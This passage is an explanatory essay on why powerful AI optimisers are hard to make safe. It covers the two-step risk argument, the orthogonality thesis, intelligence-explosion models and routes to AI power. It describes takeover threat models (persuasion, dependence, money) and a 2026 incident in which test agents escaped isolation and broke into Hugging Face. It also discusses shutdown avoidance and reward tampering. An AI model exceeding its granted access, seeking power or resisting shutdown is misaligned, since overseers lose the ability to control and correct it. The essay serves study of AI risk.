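# Why a powerful AI optimiser is hard to make safe

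## The two-step argument and where it came from

Many researchers worry that a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) system could do enormous harm while pursuing a goal that looks innocent. In the early 2010s, a small group of philosophers and computer researchers, centred on two institutes in Oxford and California, turned that worry into a two-step argument. The first step is that AI could far exceed human capability and so gain great power. The second is that it is extremely hard to give such a system motivations that are safe once it has that power.

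Stuart Armstrong, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained the argument with the example of a spam filter, which appears in the short online summary *AI risk*. The filter's only job is to reduce the number of spam messages that people receive. An ordinary filter can do this only by sorting mail. If the filter became extremely intelligent and powerful but kept the same job, it could also reduce spam by killing every spammer, shutting down the internet, or killing everyone. None of these plans conflicts with the goal as the programmers wrote it. A human assistant would take it for granted that "filter out the spam" includes "and don't kill everyone". The filter might know that its programmers meant this too, but it would have no reason to comply, because it pursues only what they programmed.

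Armstrong told the story with an anti-virus program in The Next Web's *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all* (2014). His interviewer asked why programmers couldn't add a rule against killing humans. Armstrong replied that they would first have to define humans, life and death, and that if they managed that, the system would bury everyone ten kilometres down in concrete bunkers, on feeding drips, because every other arrangement would score worse. He called the example "sort of" silly. It illustrates the reasoning but is not evidence about what anyone will build.

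### The premises

Each of the two steps bundles together several claims. In order, they are:

1. AI systems could come to exceed the best humans by a wide margin at achieving goals in nearly every domain.
2. A system that capable could gain great power over the world.
3. Greater intelligence does not bring good goals with it.
4. The goals that people know how to state leave out much of what people care about.
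5. Most goals give a system reason to seek power and resources and to avoid shutdown.
6. Therefore a very powerful AI system is likely to do serious harm unless its designers first solve a difficult problem.

Premises 1 and 2 make up the first step, and premises 3 to 5 the second. According to the argument, intelligence does not supply good goals, so a machine clever enough to run the world might not be wise enough to run it well. Designers must therefore put in the right goals themselves, and they would probably fail because they cannot state those goals completely. The claim about power and resources is meant to show that a system with a badly chosen goal would not pursue it harmlessly, because it can usually get more of whatever it is after by taking things that people need.

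Defenders of the argument are not equally confident in all of these claims. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian half of the group, set out its own version in *Four Background Claims* (2015): general intelligence is a real thing, machines could have much more of it than humans, the decisions of such machines would shape the future, and the results would not be good by default. MIRI considered the third claim, the step from capability to power, the most uncertain of the four, though it still expected the claim to be true. The doubt is that a single system, however clever, might never out-compete humanity as a whole and would have to trade and cooperate like everybody else.

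### Optimisers, utility functions and goals

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on some goal. Its optimisation power is how well it achieves its goals, whatever they are, across many environments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, describes this power in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. For example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue steered the board towards positions it counted as wins, while Garry Kasparov, the world champion, steered it the other way. The higher the required rank, the fewer outcomes qualify, so a stronger optimiser can steer the future into a smaller set of outcomes.

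Deep Blue could do this only on a chessboard. In Yudkowsky's example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. A superintelligence is a system much better than the best humans at achieving goals in nearly every domain, so it would have at least the engineer's breadth.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, objected that the word "intelligence" carries too much praise. Psychologists have found that people associate intelligence with being careful, correct and socially competent, and think of it as the opposite of dishonest. People who hear "superintelligent machine" may therefore imagine a machine with good character. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote "machine superoptimizer" instead, because a machine can be very good at achieving goals without being honest or modest.

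These authors usually represented a system's goal by a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, which the system tries to make as high as it can on average. The average matters because no system knows for certain what its actions will lead to. For each plan, it multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome under the plan, and adds up the results:

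expected utility of a plan = sum of (probability of each outcome × utility of that outcome)

Suppose again that we have a spam filter, and that its utility is minus one for every spam message that reaches an inbox this year. It can sort the mail, which has a 90% chance of letting through 1,000 messages and a 10% chance of letting through 5,000. Or it can try to shut down the internet, in which case no spam arrives if it succeeds and 5,000 messages arrive if it fails. A weak filter has perhaps a 1% chance of succeeding, and a powerful one 80%.

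| Plan | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the mail | 0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × (−5,000) | −1,400 |
| Shut down the internet (weak filter) | 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−5,000) | −4,950 |
| Shut down the internet (powerful filter) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5,000) | −1,000 |

With the same utility function, the filter sorts the mail when it is weak but shuts down the internet once its chance of succeeding passes 72%. Its programmers could have watched the weak filter behave well for years and learned very little about what it would do with more power. The calculation leaves out the harm to hospitals and banks that lose their connections, so that harm doesn't affect the filter's choice.

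The filter's final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, is fewer spam messages. Control of the network is an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. Someone who sees only the instrumental goal might think the filter wants power for its own sake, when power is only a means of reducing spam.

### From Good to Bostrom

Parts of the argument are much older than the institutes that assembled it. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog) traced them to 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler warned that people were creating their own successors. In 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers soon and at some stage take control.

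The mechanism behind the first step came from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965) observed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine that surpassed every human at such work could therefore design a better machine, which could design an even better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", a rapid growth in capability as AI systems improve the systems that do the improving.

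Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In its most famous line, he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky left out that condition when he quoted the passage in 2013, even though the second step of the argument starts there. Good had already written in 1959, as lukeprog records, that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, and in 1970 he urged people to watch the machines' "motivation" as they would a politician's.

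The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky came closer still to the second step. Minsky (1984) wrote an epilogue to *True Names*, a novel by Vernor Vinge, and Muehlhauser and Helm reprint its warning at length. Minsky began with the ordinary risk that delegating a task leaves more room for accidents the more freedom a servant has to choose the means. He doubted that clearer instructions would solve this, because people's goals are ambiguous and people deceive themselves about what they want. He thought the greatest risk would come from goal-achieving programs that make themselves more powerful. With those, "the slightest accident of careless design" could put the machines' goals ahead of human ones.

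Minsky's warning takes up a few paragraphs. The Singularity Institute, since renamed MIRI, later developed a research programme on the subject. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote a general overview of the risk for the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) thought the more plausible danger was an AI system's indifference to people, since human survival takes scarce resources and the system might have other uses for them. They dismissed the robot rebellion of science fiction, in which machines come to resent their masters.

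In a 2012 paper for the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser and Helm compared a superintelligent machine to a "Golem Genie" with two properties, superpower and literalness, which closely match the two steps. *Thinking inside the box*, the Oxford institute's paper from the same year, summarises the whole argument in its abstract. It states that human-level intelligence is probably not an upper limit for machines, that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to possibly flawed goals, and that solving the problem in general has proved considerably harder than expected. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who led the Oxford institute, published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in the journal *Futures*, judged it markedly clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature.

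### Yudkowsky's theses of 2013

A year before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky condensed the case into a list, MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). The five theses are:

- The intelligence explosion: a sufficiently smart AI system can make large gains from things it can do quickly, such as improving its own algorithms or acquiring server time, and it will reach very high levels of intelligence before those gains run out.
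- The orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.
- Instrumental convergence: many different final goals give reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. Someone who wants a galaxy full of happy beings needs matter and energy, and so does a machine that makes paperclips.
- The complexity of value: no short formula captures what people value, even after they have reflected on it and corrected their mistakes.
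- The fragility of value: a goal that is 90% right does not deliver 90% of the value, just as dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly does not reach somebody who is 90% similar to the right person.

From these Yudkowsky drew two further claims, which he called lemmas. One is that a set of good-sounding instructions will lead to a bad outcome. For example, a machine told to make people happy will turn their pleasure centres up to maximum. He thought designers should instead build a machine that works out what people would want if they knew more and understood themselves better, an approach Bostrom had named indirect normativity.

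The other lemma is called "large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness". A Friendly AI, in Yudkowsky's usage, is one with benevolent motivations that stay the same as the system improves itself. The difficulty is bounded because building such an AI is possible. If almost any goal can go with high intelligence, so can a good one. The difficulty is extra because it comes on top of the work of building a powerful AI. Yudkowsky gave two reasons for thinking it large. Designers have to get the goal right, and the rest of the system has to be clean enough to keep that goal unchanged through a billion rounds of self-modification. A sloppier system, such as one that rewrites itself by random variation and selection, might set off an intelligence explosion without preserving any goal.

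If safety takes extra time, a careless team can finish first. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two equally talented teams start together, and that a powerful AI takes ten years to build but a safe one takes fourteen. The careless team finishes four years ahead. Yudkowsky concluded that a careful project needs some advantage over its rivals and that nobody should leave this to chance. However, MIRI did not estimate how much difficulty safety adds, and the policy conclusion depends heavily on that amount. If safety adds a few months, a careful team needs only a modest head start, but if it adds several decades, a careful team would find the race almost impossible to win.

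### The machine these authors imagined

The idea of carrying one goal intact through a billion modifications assumes a particular kind of machine. In MIRI's 2015 description, one part of the system predicts the outcomes of various actions, and another part ranks those outcomes. The system then takes the action that leads to the highest-ranked outcome. Programmers supply the standard for ranking, and in principle they could change it from "cure cancer" to "make paperclips" without changing anything else.

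Yudkowsky used this design to argue that a highly capable machine could have a worthless goal. The design starts with a system that can answer a purely factual question about how many paperclips each possible action would lead to. Its answers are then connected to motors, so that it carries out the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. The resulting agent seeks paperclips, and it gets better at this as its factual answers improve.

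Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind a future design whose utility function assigns value to states of the world itself. They explicitly excluded the reinforcement learning agents of their day, which learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Such an agent might tamper with its own reward signal instead of changing the world, and they doubted that it could become superintelligent.

This picture had a hopeful side. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that a programmer could see from Deep Blue's code that it searched for winning positions, even though nobody could tell from the code whether it would beat Kasparov. They hoped that engineers might similarly guarantee what an advanced AI was trying to do, even where nobody could foresee whether it would succeed. The picture also made the exact content of the goal an obvious place to look for problems. If, as MIRI put it, computers do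 exactly what people program them to do, then the most direct way for a machine to reach a future without cancer may be to kidnap people for experiments.

Companies now train language models on vast amounts of data and do not write a final goal into a separate component, so it is an open question how far the picture fits these models. Good, the earliest of these writers, guessed better than his successors how AI would be built. In 1965 he expected that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

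### Three strengths of conclusion

People who accept the premises draw different conclusions from them. The mildest is that making a powerful AI safe takes a lot of work beyond making it powerful. Yudkowsky's claim that safety adds a bounded extra difficulty is one version of this, and the Oxford abstract's remark that the problem has proved harder than expected is another. Someone can believe this and still expect engineers to finish the work in time.

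A stronger conclusion is that danger is the default. MIRI took this position in 2015, using "default" to mean what happens if developers make AI more capable and do nothing else. *AI risk* similarly argues that most goals become dangerous once an AI is powerful, but it treats neither the great power nor the danger as certain, only as probable enough that nobody should dismiss the risk.

The strongest conclusion is that extinction is the default. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues had written only that a broad range of AI designs could cause human extinction. In his later "list of lethalities", which MIRI hosts on its website, Yudkowsky writes that with the techniques developers have, they are not on course for even a significant chance that anyone survives. "Default" has come to mean what will happen given the safety work people are actually doing, so the claim is now a forecast about laboratories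 and governments as well as machines.

That forecast needs premises beyond the two-step argument. Developers would have to succeed on their first try with a system able to kill everyone, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. They would have to do it under time pressure, as more and more rivals became able to build such a system. And safety methods that worked on weaker systems would have to work on much stronger ones, which Yudkowsky thinks unlikely. He does not call the problem unsolvable, and thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

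Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, with time to notice mistakes and recover from them, has good reason to reject extinction as the default outcome. They would still need to explain how to give the spam filter a goal that stays safe at any level of power. But the difficulty of writing such a goal does not alone show that anyone will build a system powerful enough for the failure to be fatal.

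## How a capable AI system could become very powerful

The usual account of how an AI system would gain that much power has three stages. Machines have physical advantages over brains, AI systems use those advantages to build better AI systems, and the resulting capability gives them influence over people and institutions. Someone can accept one stage and reject the next. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, accepted much of the first stage but expected the second to go quite differently from how Yudkowsky imagined it.

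### Advantages over the brain

*Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) describes advantages that a machine with roughly human abilities would have over a human. The most obvious is size. A human brain has fewer than 100 billion neurons and can't add many more, because it has to fit in a skull and run on what a body eats, whereas a machine could fill a warehouse. A machine could also think faster, since nerve fibres carry signals at about 75 metres a second at most, and signals in electronic hardware travel millions of times faster.

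Software is also easy to copy. Training a physicist takes more than twenty years, but once a program can do a physicist's work, a second copy needs only hardware to run on. Engineers can edit the program, check whether the change helped, and undo it if it didn't. Copies may also share a final goal, so they would need much less of the bargaining that slows down groups of people. Muehlhauser and Salamon called such a group a "copy clan". A person whose salary rises a hundredfold has no more working hours in a day, but a copy clan could spend the extra money on hardware and get roughly a hundred times as many, provided the work can be split into parallel pieces.

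*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many copies of an AI researcher one company could run if AI systems reached expert level. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. On one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Allowing for error, the range is 2 million to 200 million.

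The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than current ones. Twenty million copies would also be less useful than twenty million independent minds, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence, and that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one.

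Hanson accepted the idea of copying itself. Yudkowsky recounts that Hanson had already modelled an economy in which computers run copies of scanned human brains, and found that it might double in size within months. But that growth would be spread across a whole economy of firms and workers, and it would not require any one machine to get far ahead of the others.

### Machines that design better machines

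One machine can get far ahead of the others only if something like Good's intelligence explosion happens, with each system better than the last at building its successor. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) identified the assumption this process depends on. His "proportionality thesis" holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. But if each gain is only half as large as the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started.

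Chalmers had in mind machines as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, so he needed the thesis to hold for a long time. His evidence was that Alan Turing had only slightly more design ability than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also objects that Chalmers equates intelligence with design ability, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

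A simple equation makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Let I be a system's capability, and suppose that capability drives its own growth:

dI/dt = cI^k

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability grows. The constant c sets the starting pace, and k determines how much each gain adds to the speed of further gains. When capability doubles, the speed also doubles if k is 1. It rises by only 41% if k is 0.5, and by 183% if k is 1.5. Starting from I = 1, with c at 0.1 a year, capability develops like this:

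| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | unbounded |

After five years the three systems are hard to tell apart, especially if the measures of capability are rough. After nineteen years one is a hundred times more capable than another. So a few years of steady progress are weak evidence about which curve AI is on.

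The word "unbounded" describes the equation, not a machine. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Some limit would intervene first. Thorstad gives the example of a famous 1960 model that fitted this kind of curve to the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations projection he cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion. Ord replies that even if a curve fits for only a short time, capability may grow enormously before the curve fails.

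Ord also shows that the equation makes explosions look easier than they are, because in it every gain feeds back instantly. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this loop the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, capability can still grow faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite by a fixed date. In the last column of the table, where k is 1.5, capability at year 20 is about 53 if gains feed back once a year, instead of unbounded if they feed back continuously.

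How fast a chain reaction grows depends partly on how long each cycle takes. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes because a small fraction of them were released late. If the reaction had reached the same 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that improves itself by rewriting software has a much shorter cycle than one that needs a new chip factory.

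In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single system could run such a loop by itself. Hanson asked readers to consider a company with tools that were good at improving one another. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had followed roughly this strategy in the 1960s. His group invented the mouse, among other things, but it never pulled far ahead of the rest of the industry. Hanson's explanation was that useful improvements come from many places, and their inventors sell them or others copy them. Yudkowsky thought this history was a poor guide. He argued that people gained a great deal from farming, science and computers but could never use those gains to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI system could use its gains to enlarge or speed up its own mind.

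AI development up to 2026 looks more like what Hanson described, with several large companies at similar levels of capability and thousands of people working on each new system. Yudkowsky's prediction could still be right, because it was about systems that can do AI research themselves.

### Do good ideas run out?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and the ones that remain are harder. The American drug regulator approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Replacing human researchers with machines doesn't replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

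This is a good reason to doubt the proportionality thesis, but it doesn't show that k is below 1. Economists have a standard equation for research that already includes the pond. In the version that Ord sets out, one number, λ, measures how much output rises when more researchers work at once. Another, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. The two effects then combine into

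k = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates if the benefit of the extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the work.

Chan and colleagues use historical estimates from three areas of AI research, which average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, making k about 1.39. They calculate that after full automation, progress would speed up to ten times its present rate in about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it.

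There are good reasons not to rely on this result. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they discover, whereas economists usually set λ at 1 or less because researchers duplicate one another's work. With λ at 1 and the same β, k would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate. Chan and colleagues suspect an upward bias, because computing power grew quickly over the years the data cover, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips. In two of the three areas, the range of plausible values includes some at which progress would not accelerate. However, most of the estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, so the true figure could be higher.

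### When part of the work stays slow

The growth equation for full automation also says nothing about the period before it. Suppose that a research project takes 100 days, and that AI makes 50 of those days' tasks instantaneous. The other 50 days remain, so the project goes twice as fast. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work instantaneous, then

speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

| Share of work made instantaneous | Speed-up |
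|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 51% | 2.04 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 98% | 50 |
| 99% | 100 |

Going from 50% to 51% removes one of the 50 remaining days, which hardly matters, but going from 98% to 99% removes one of the last two and doubles the speed.

Thorstad argues against the intelligence explosion by considering a case where AI can speed up only 90% of the work. However good AI becomes at that 90%, the remaining 10% limits the whole process to a tenfold speed-up. Training, experiments or chip production could be the bottleneck. Training a leading model can take three months or more, experiments need scarce computing power, and new chips need factories, mines and power stations.

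The same formula suggests that there may be little warning, because most of the acceleration comes at the end. A laboratory could automate four-fifths of its work, see research go five times faster, and still have seen very little of what full automation would do. The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks, whereas researchers with cheap machine labour and scarce computing power would presumably choose different experiments, such as smaller ones. According to Chan and colleagues, economic modelling suggests that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks, but nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

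A less dramatic possibility is that AI progress speeds up only temporarily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that uses its chips at 50% efficiency. AI may improve it very quickly, but only by a factor of two. If AI is good at improving parts like this but poor at inventing new kinds of model, progress will speed up until these gains run out, and will then be limited by the slower pace of invention.

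### Where the feedback loop stood in autumn 2026

The best-known measure of the trend comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, although a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

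Chan and colleagues extend the trend and tentatively estimate that by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to finish research projects that take several months. If a system succeeds half the time, someone still has to check which attempts worked, and good test results don't always make real work faster.

Anthropic has also published figures on its own research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. According to ratings by Anthropic's own models, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Even if AI did that 26% instantly, the formula above would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times.

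A change of that size would be hard to see from outside, and outside measures show no sharp acceleration in 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch had measured since 2024.

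Cunningham and colleagues used this index to estimate how strong the feedback loop is. They asked when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in the number of human researchers or the computing power for training. The answer depends on three quantities: how much a given increase in research effort improves the efficiency of algorithms, how many index points that improvement is worth, and how much research effort each index point adds. Their rough estimates of the first two imply that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate in this way.

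The third quantity is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A rate of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same period.

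Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from people rating their own productivity. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Research needs computing power as well as labour, so it speeds up by less than the workers do. On this evidence, the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Still, 9% is an average over a year and a half, and recent gains are probably larger than early ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

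I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed every human at design. None of these models supports that certainty. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the threshold at the point where a gain in research ability speeds up further progress more than the growing difficulty slows it down, rather than at a particular level of intelligence. A machine better than every human researcher could therefore fail to set off an explosion, while a collection of machines with obvious gaps in their abilities might set one off.

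The acceleration could also be uneven. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and the tuning of algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think a runaway loop in these narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than one that includes everything else the economy needs. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to philosophical critics such as Thorstad, takes a compatible view. It concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI systems can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

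### From capability to influence

An AI system far more capable than any person would still be a program in a data centre, so it would need some way to affect the world. The literature describes four main routes, none of which requires military robots.

The first is money. A system that does valuable work brings in revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and think it already operates inside AI companies, though investors still pay for most of the expansion. But the money belongs to the company, so it gives the system power only if the system controls how people spend it or the owners have got used to following the system's advice.

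An AI system could gain power by persuading people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Handing over control of a company or a ministry is a much bigger step than giving to charity, but a system can hold a very large number of conversations at once and would only need to persuade a few well-placed people.

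The third route, gaining access to software, was hypothetical until July 2026. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 AI agents a cybersecurity test, supposedly in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. This is very far from controlling the world's computers, but the agents gained access that nobody intended to give them.

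The fourth route is dependence, which requires no intrusion. If a hospital runs its wards through an AI system and has let go of the staff who knew how to run them without it, it can't switch the system off without harming patients. Governments could end up in the same position. Chan and colleagues argue that automating key functions of the state would also reduce the number of people whose cooperation anyone needs in order to seize power. At present a ruler depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. Replacing them with AI systems would at first help whoever controls those systems, but it would also help the systems if that control turned out to be weaker than the person believed.

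The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a capable AI system will not necessarily become powerful. They distinguish what a system can do from its ability to change its environment, and they think arguments about superintelligence blur the two by using "intelligence" for both. Human brains have changed very little in thousands of years, but tools and institutions have made people far more powerful. They expect AI to add to that power as electricity did, spreading over decades as organisations learn how to use it and regulators decide where to allow it. They conclude that people can decide how much power to give AI systems, however capable those systems are.

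The economic evidence so far fits this account quite well. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The account is weaker on persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The results from Hackenburg and colleagues are some evidence against that prediction, but they don't settle it, because people who donate may be happy with their decision and so may not be acting against their own interests.

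Slow adoption is also a weaker safeguard inside an AI company than outside it. A hospital has to satisfy doctors, insurers and regulators before it changes how it works, but a laboratory needs little outside approval to use its latest model to build the next one. Chan and colleagues warn that a laboratory could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing. Armies and intelligence agencies may also move faster than hospitals if they believe a rival is ahead. So Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case that the whole economy won't change suddenly, but a weaker case against a sudden change in the capability of a few systems, which might then find their own ways to gain influence.

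### How large a gap the argument needs

The first step of the argument requires only a gap in power large enough that people could no longer stop or correct AI systems they disagreed with. An intelligence explosion would be the quickest way to produce that gap, but slower growth would also produce it unless something stopped it. In the growth equation used earlier, capability reaches 100 times its starting level after 18 years if k is 1.5, 46 years if k is 1, and 180 years if k is 0.5. The extra time would still be very valuable, since people could use it to find faults, build defences, or decide not to continue.

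Faster progress could also widen the gap between the leading AI developer and everyone else. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely available models trail the best private ones by about four months. At the present pace, that lead is small enough that others can soon match most of what any one company's system can do. If progress became ten times faster and the delay stayed the same, four months of progress would equal more than three years at today's pace. One company or government might then have systems that nobody else could resist, and Yudkowsky's picture of a single dominant machine is most plausible in that case.

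The gap could also open between people and many AI systems, none of them dominant. Firms, ministries and armies might each hand over a little more work every year because the machines do it better and competitors are doing the same. Even if each decision was reversible at the time, the whole arrangement could become very hard to undo. Hanson's fast-growing economy might end up like this, with machines doing most of the work and no single machine in charge. Systems with different goals might keep one another in check, as rival firms and states do now, but that might not protect people. The check would be weak if most of the systems were copies of a few models with the same goals.

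## Why greater intelligence need not bring better goals

What an AI system would do with great power depends on its goals. If greater intelligence brought better goals, developers could get good behaviour just by making AI more intelligent. The main reason to doubt that it does is the orthogonality thesis, one of the five theses on Yudkowsky's list.

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012) stated the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like the two axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, more or less every point on the graph is a possible agent.

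Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning (working out which actions will bring about a given result). The definition does not include judging which results are worth having.

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI system whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. To do this well, the system would have to understand metals, markets and human psychology, including why people might object to its plans. But it could understand all of this and still care only about paperclips.

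Bostrom thought people underestimate how strange a mind could be because they compare it with the minds they know. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but they had nearly identical brains, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, because it would have evolved, but an AI system need not care about any of these.

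The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a system with an urgent goal of becoming stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

An obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good, and that this knowledge would move it to act. The philosopher David Hume's theory of motivation rules this out. Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. For example, the belief that a donation would save a life leads to a donation only if the person also cares about saving lives. Philosophers still dispute this theory, so Bostrom described three ways in which the thesis could be true without it:

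- Beliefs might motivate by themselves, but a strong enough desire could outweigh them. The paperclip maximiser would feel some pull from the belief that killing is wrong, and a stronger pull towards paperclips.
- An agent might be extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
- Engineers might be able to build a powerful planning system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire.

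The thesis can also hold if moral facts exist and anyone who fully understands them will act on them, because an agent might be excellent at planning but lack whatever ability full understanding requires. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be very good at getting what he wants, for example by moving all his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

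This defence works because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. A system that is good enough at planning could be dangerous whether or not we call it intelligent, so the risk remains even if someone defines true intelligence to include moral understanding.

### AIXI, an agent with a replaceable goal

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong defended a restricted version, which holds that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complicated to handle and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argued for it in three steps, which concern idealised agents, human-level AI and superhuman AI.

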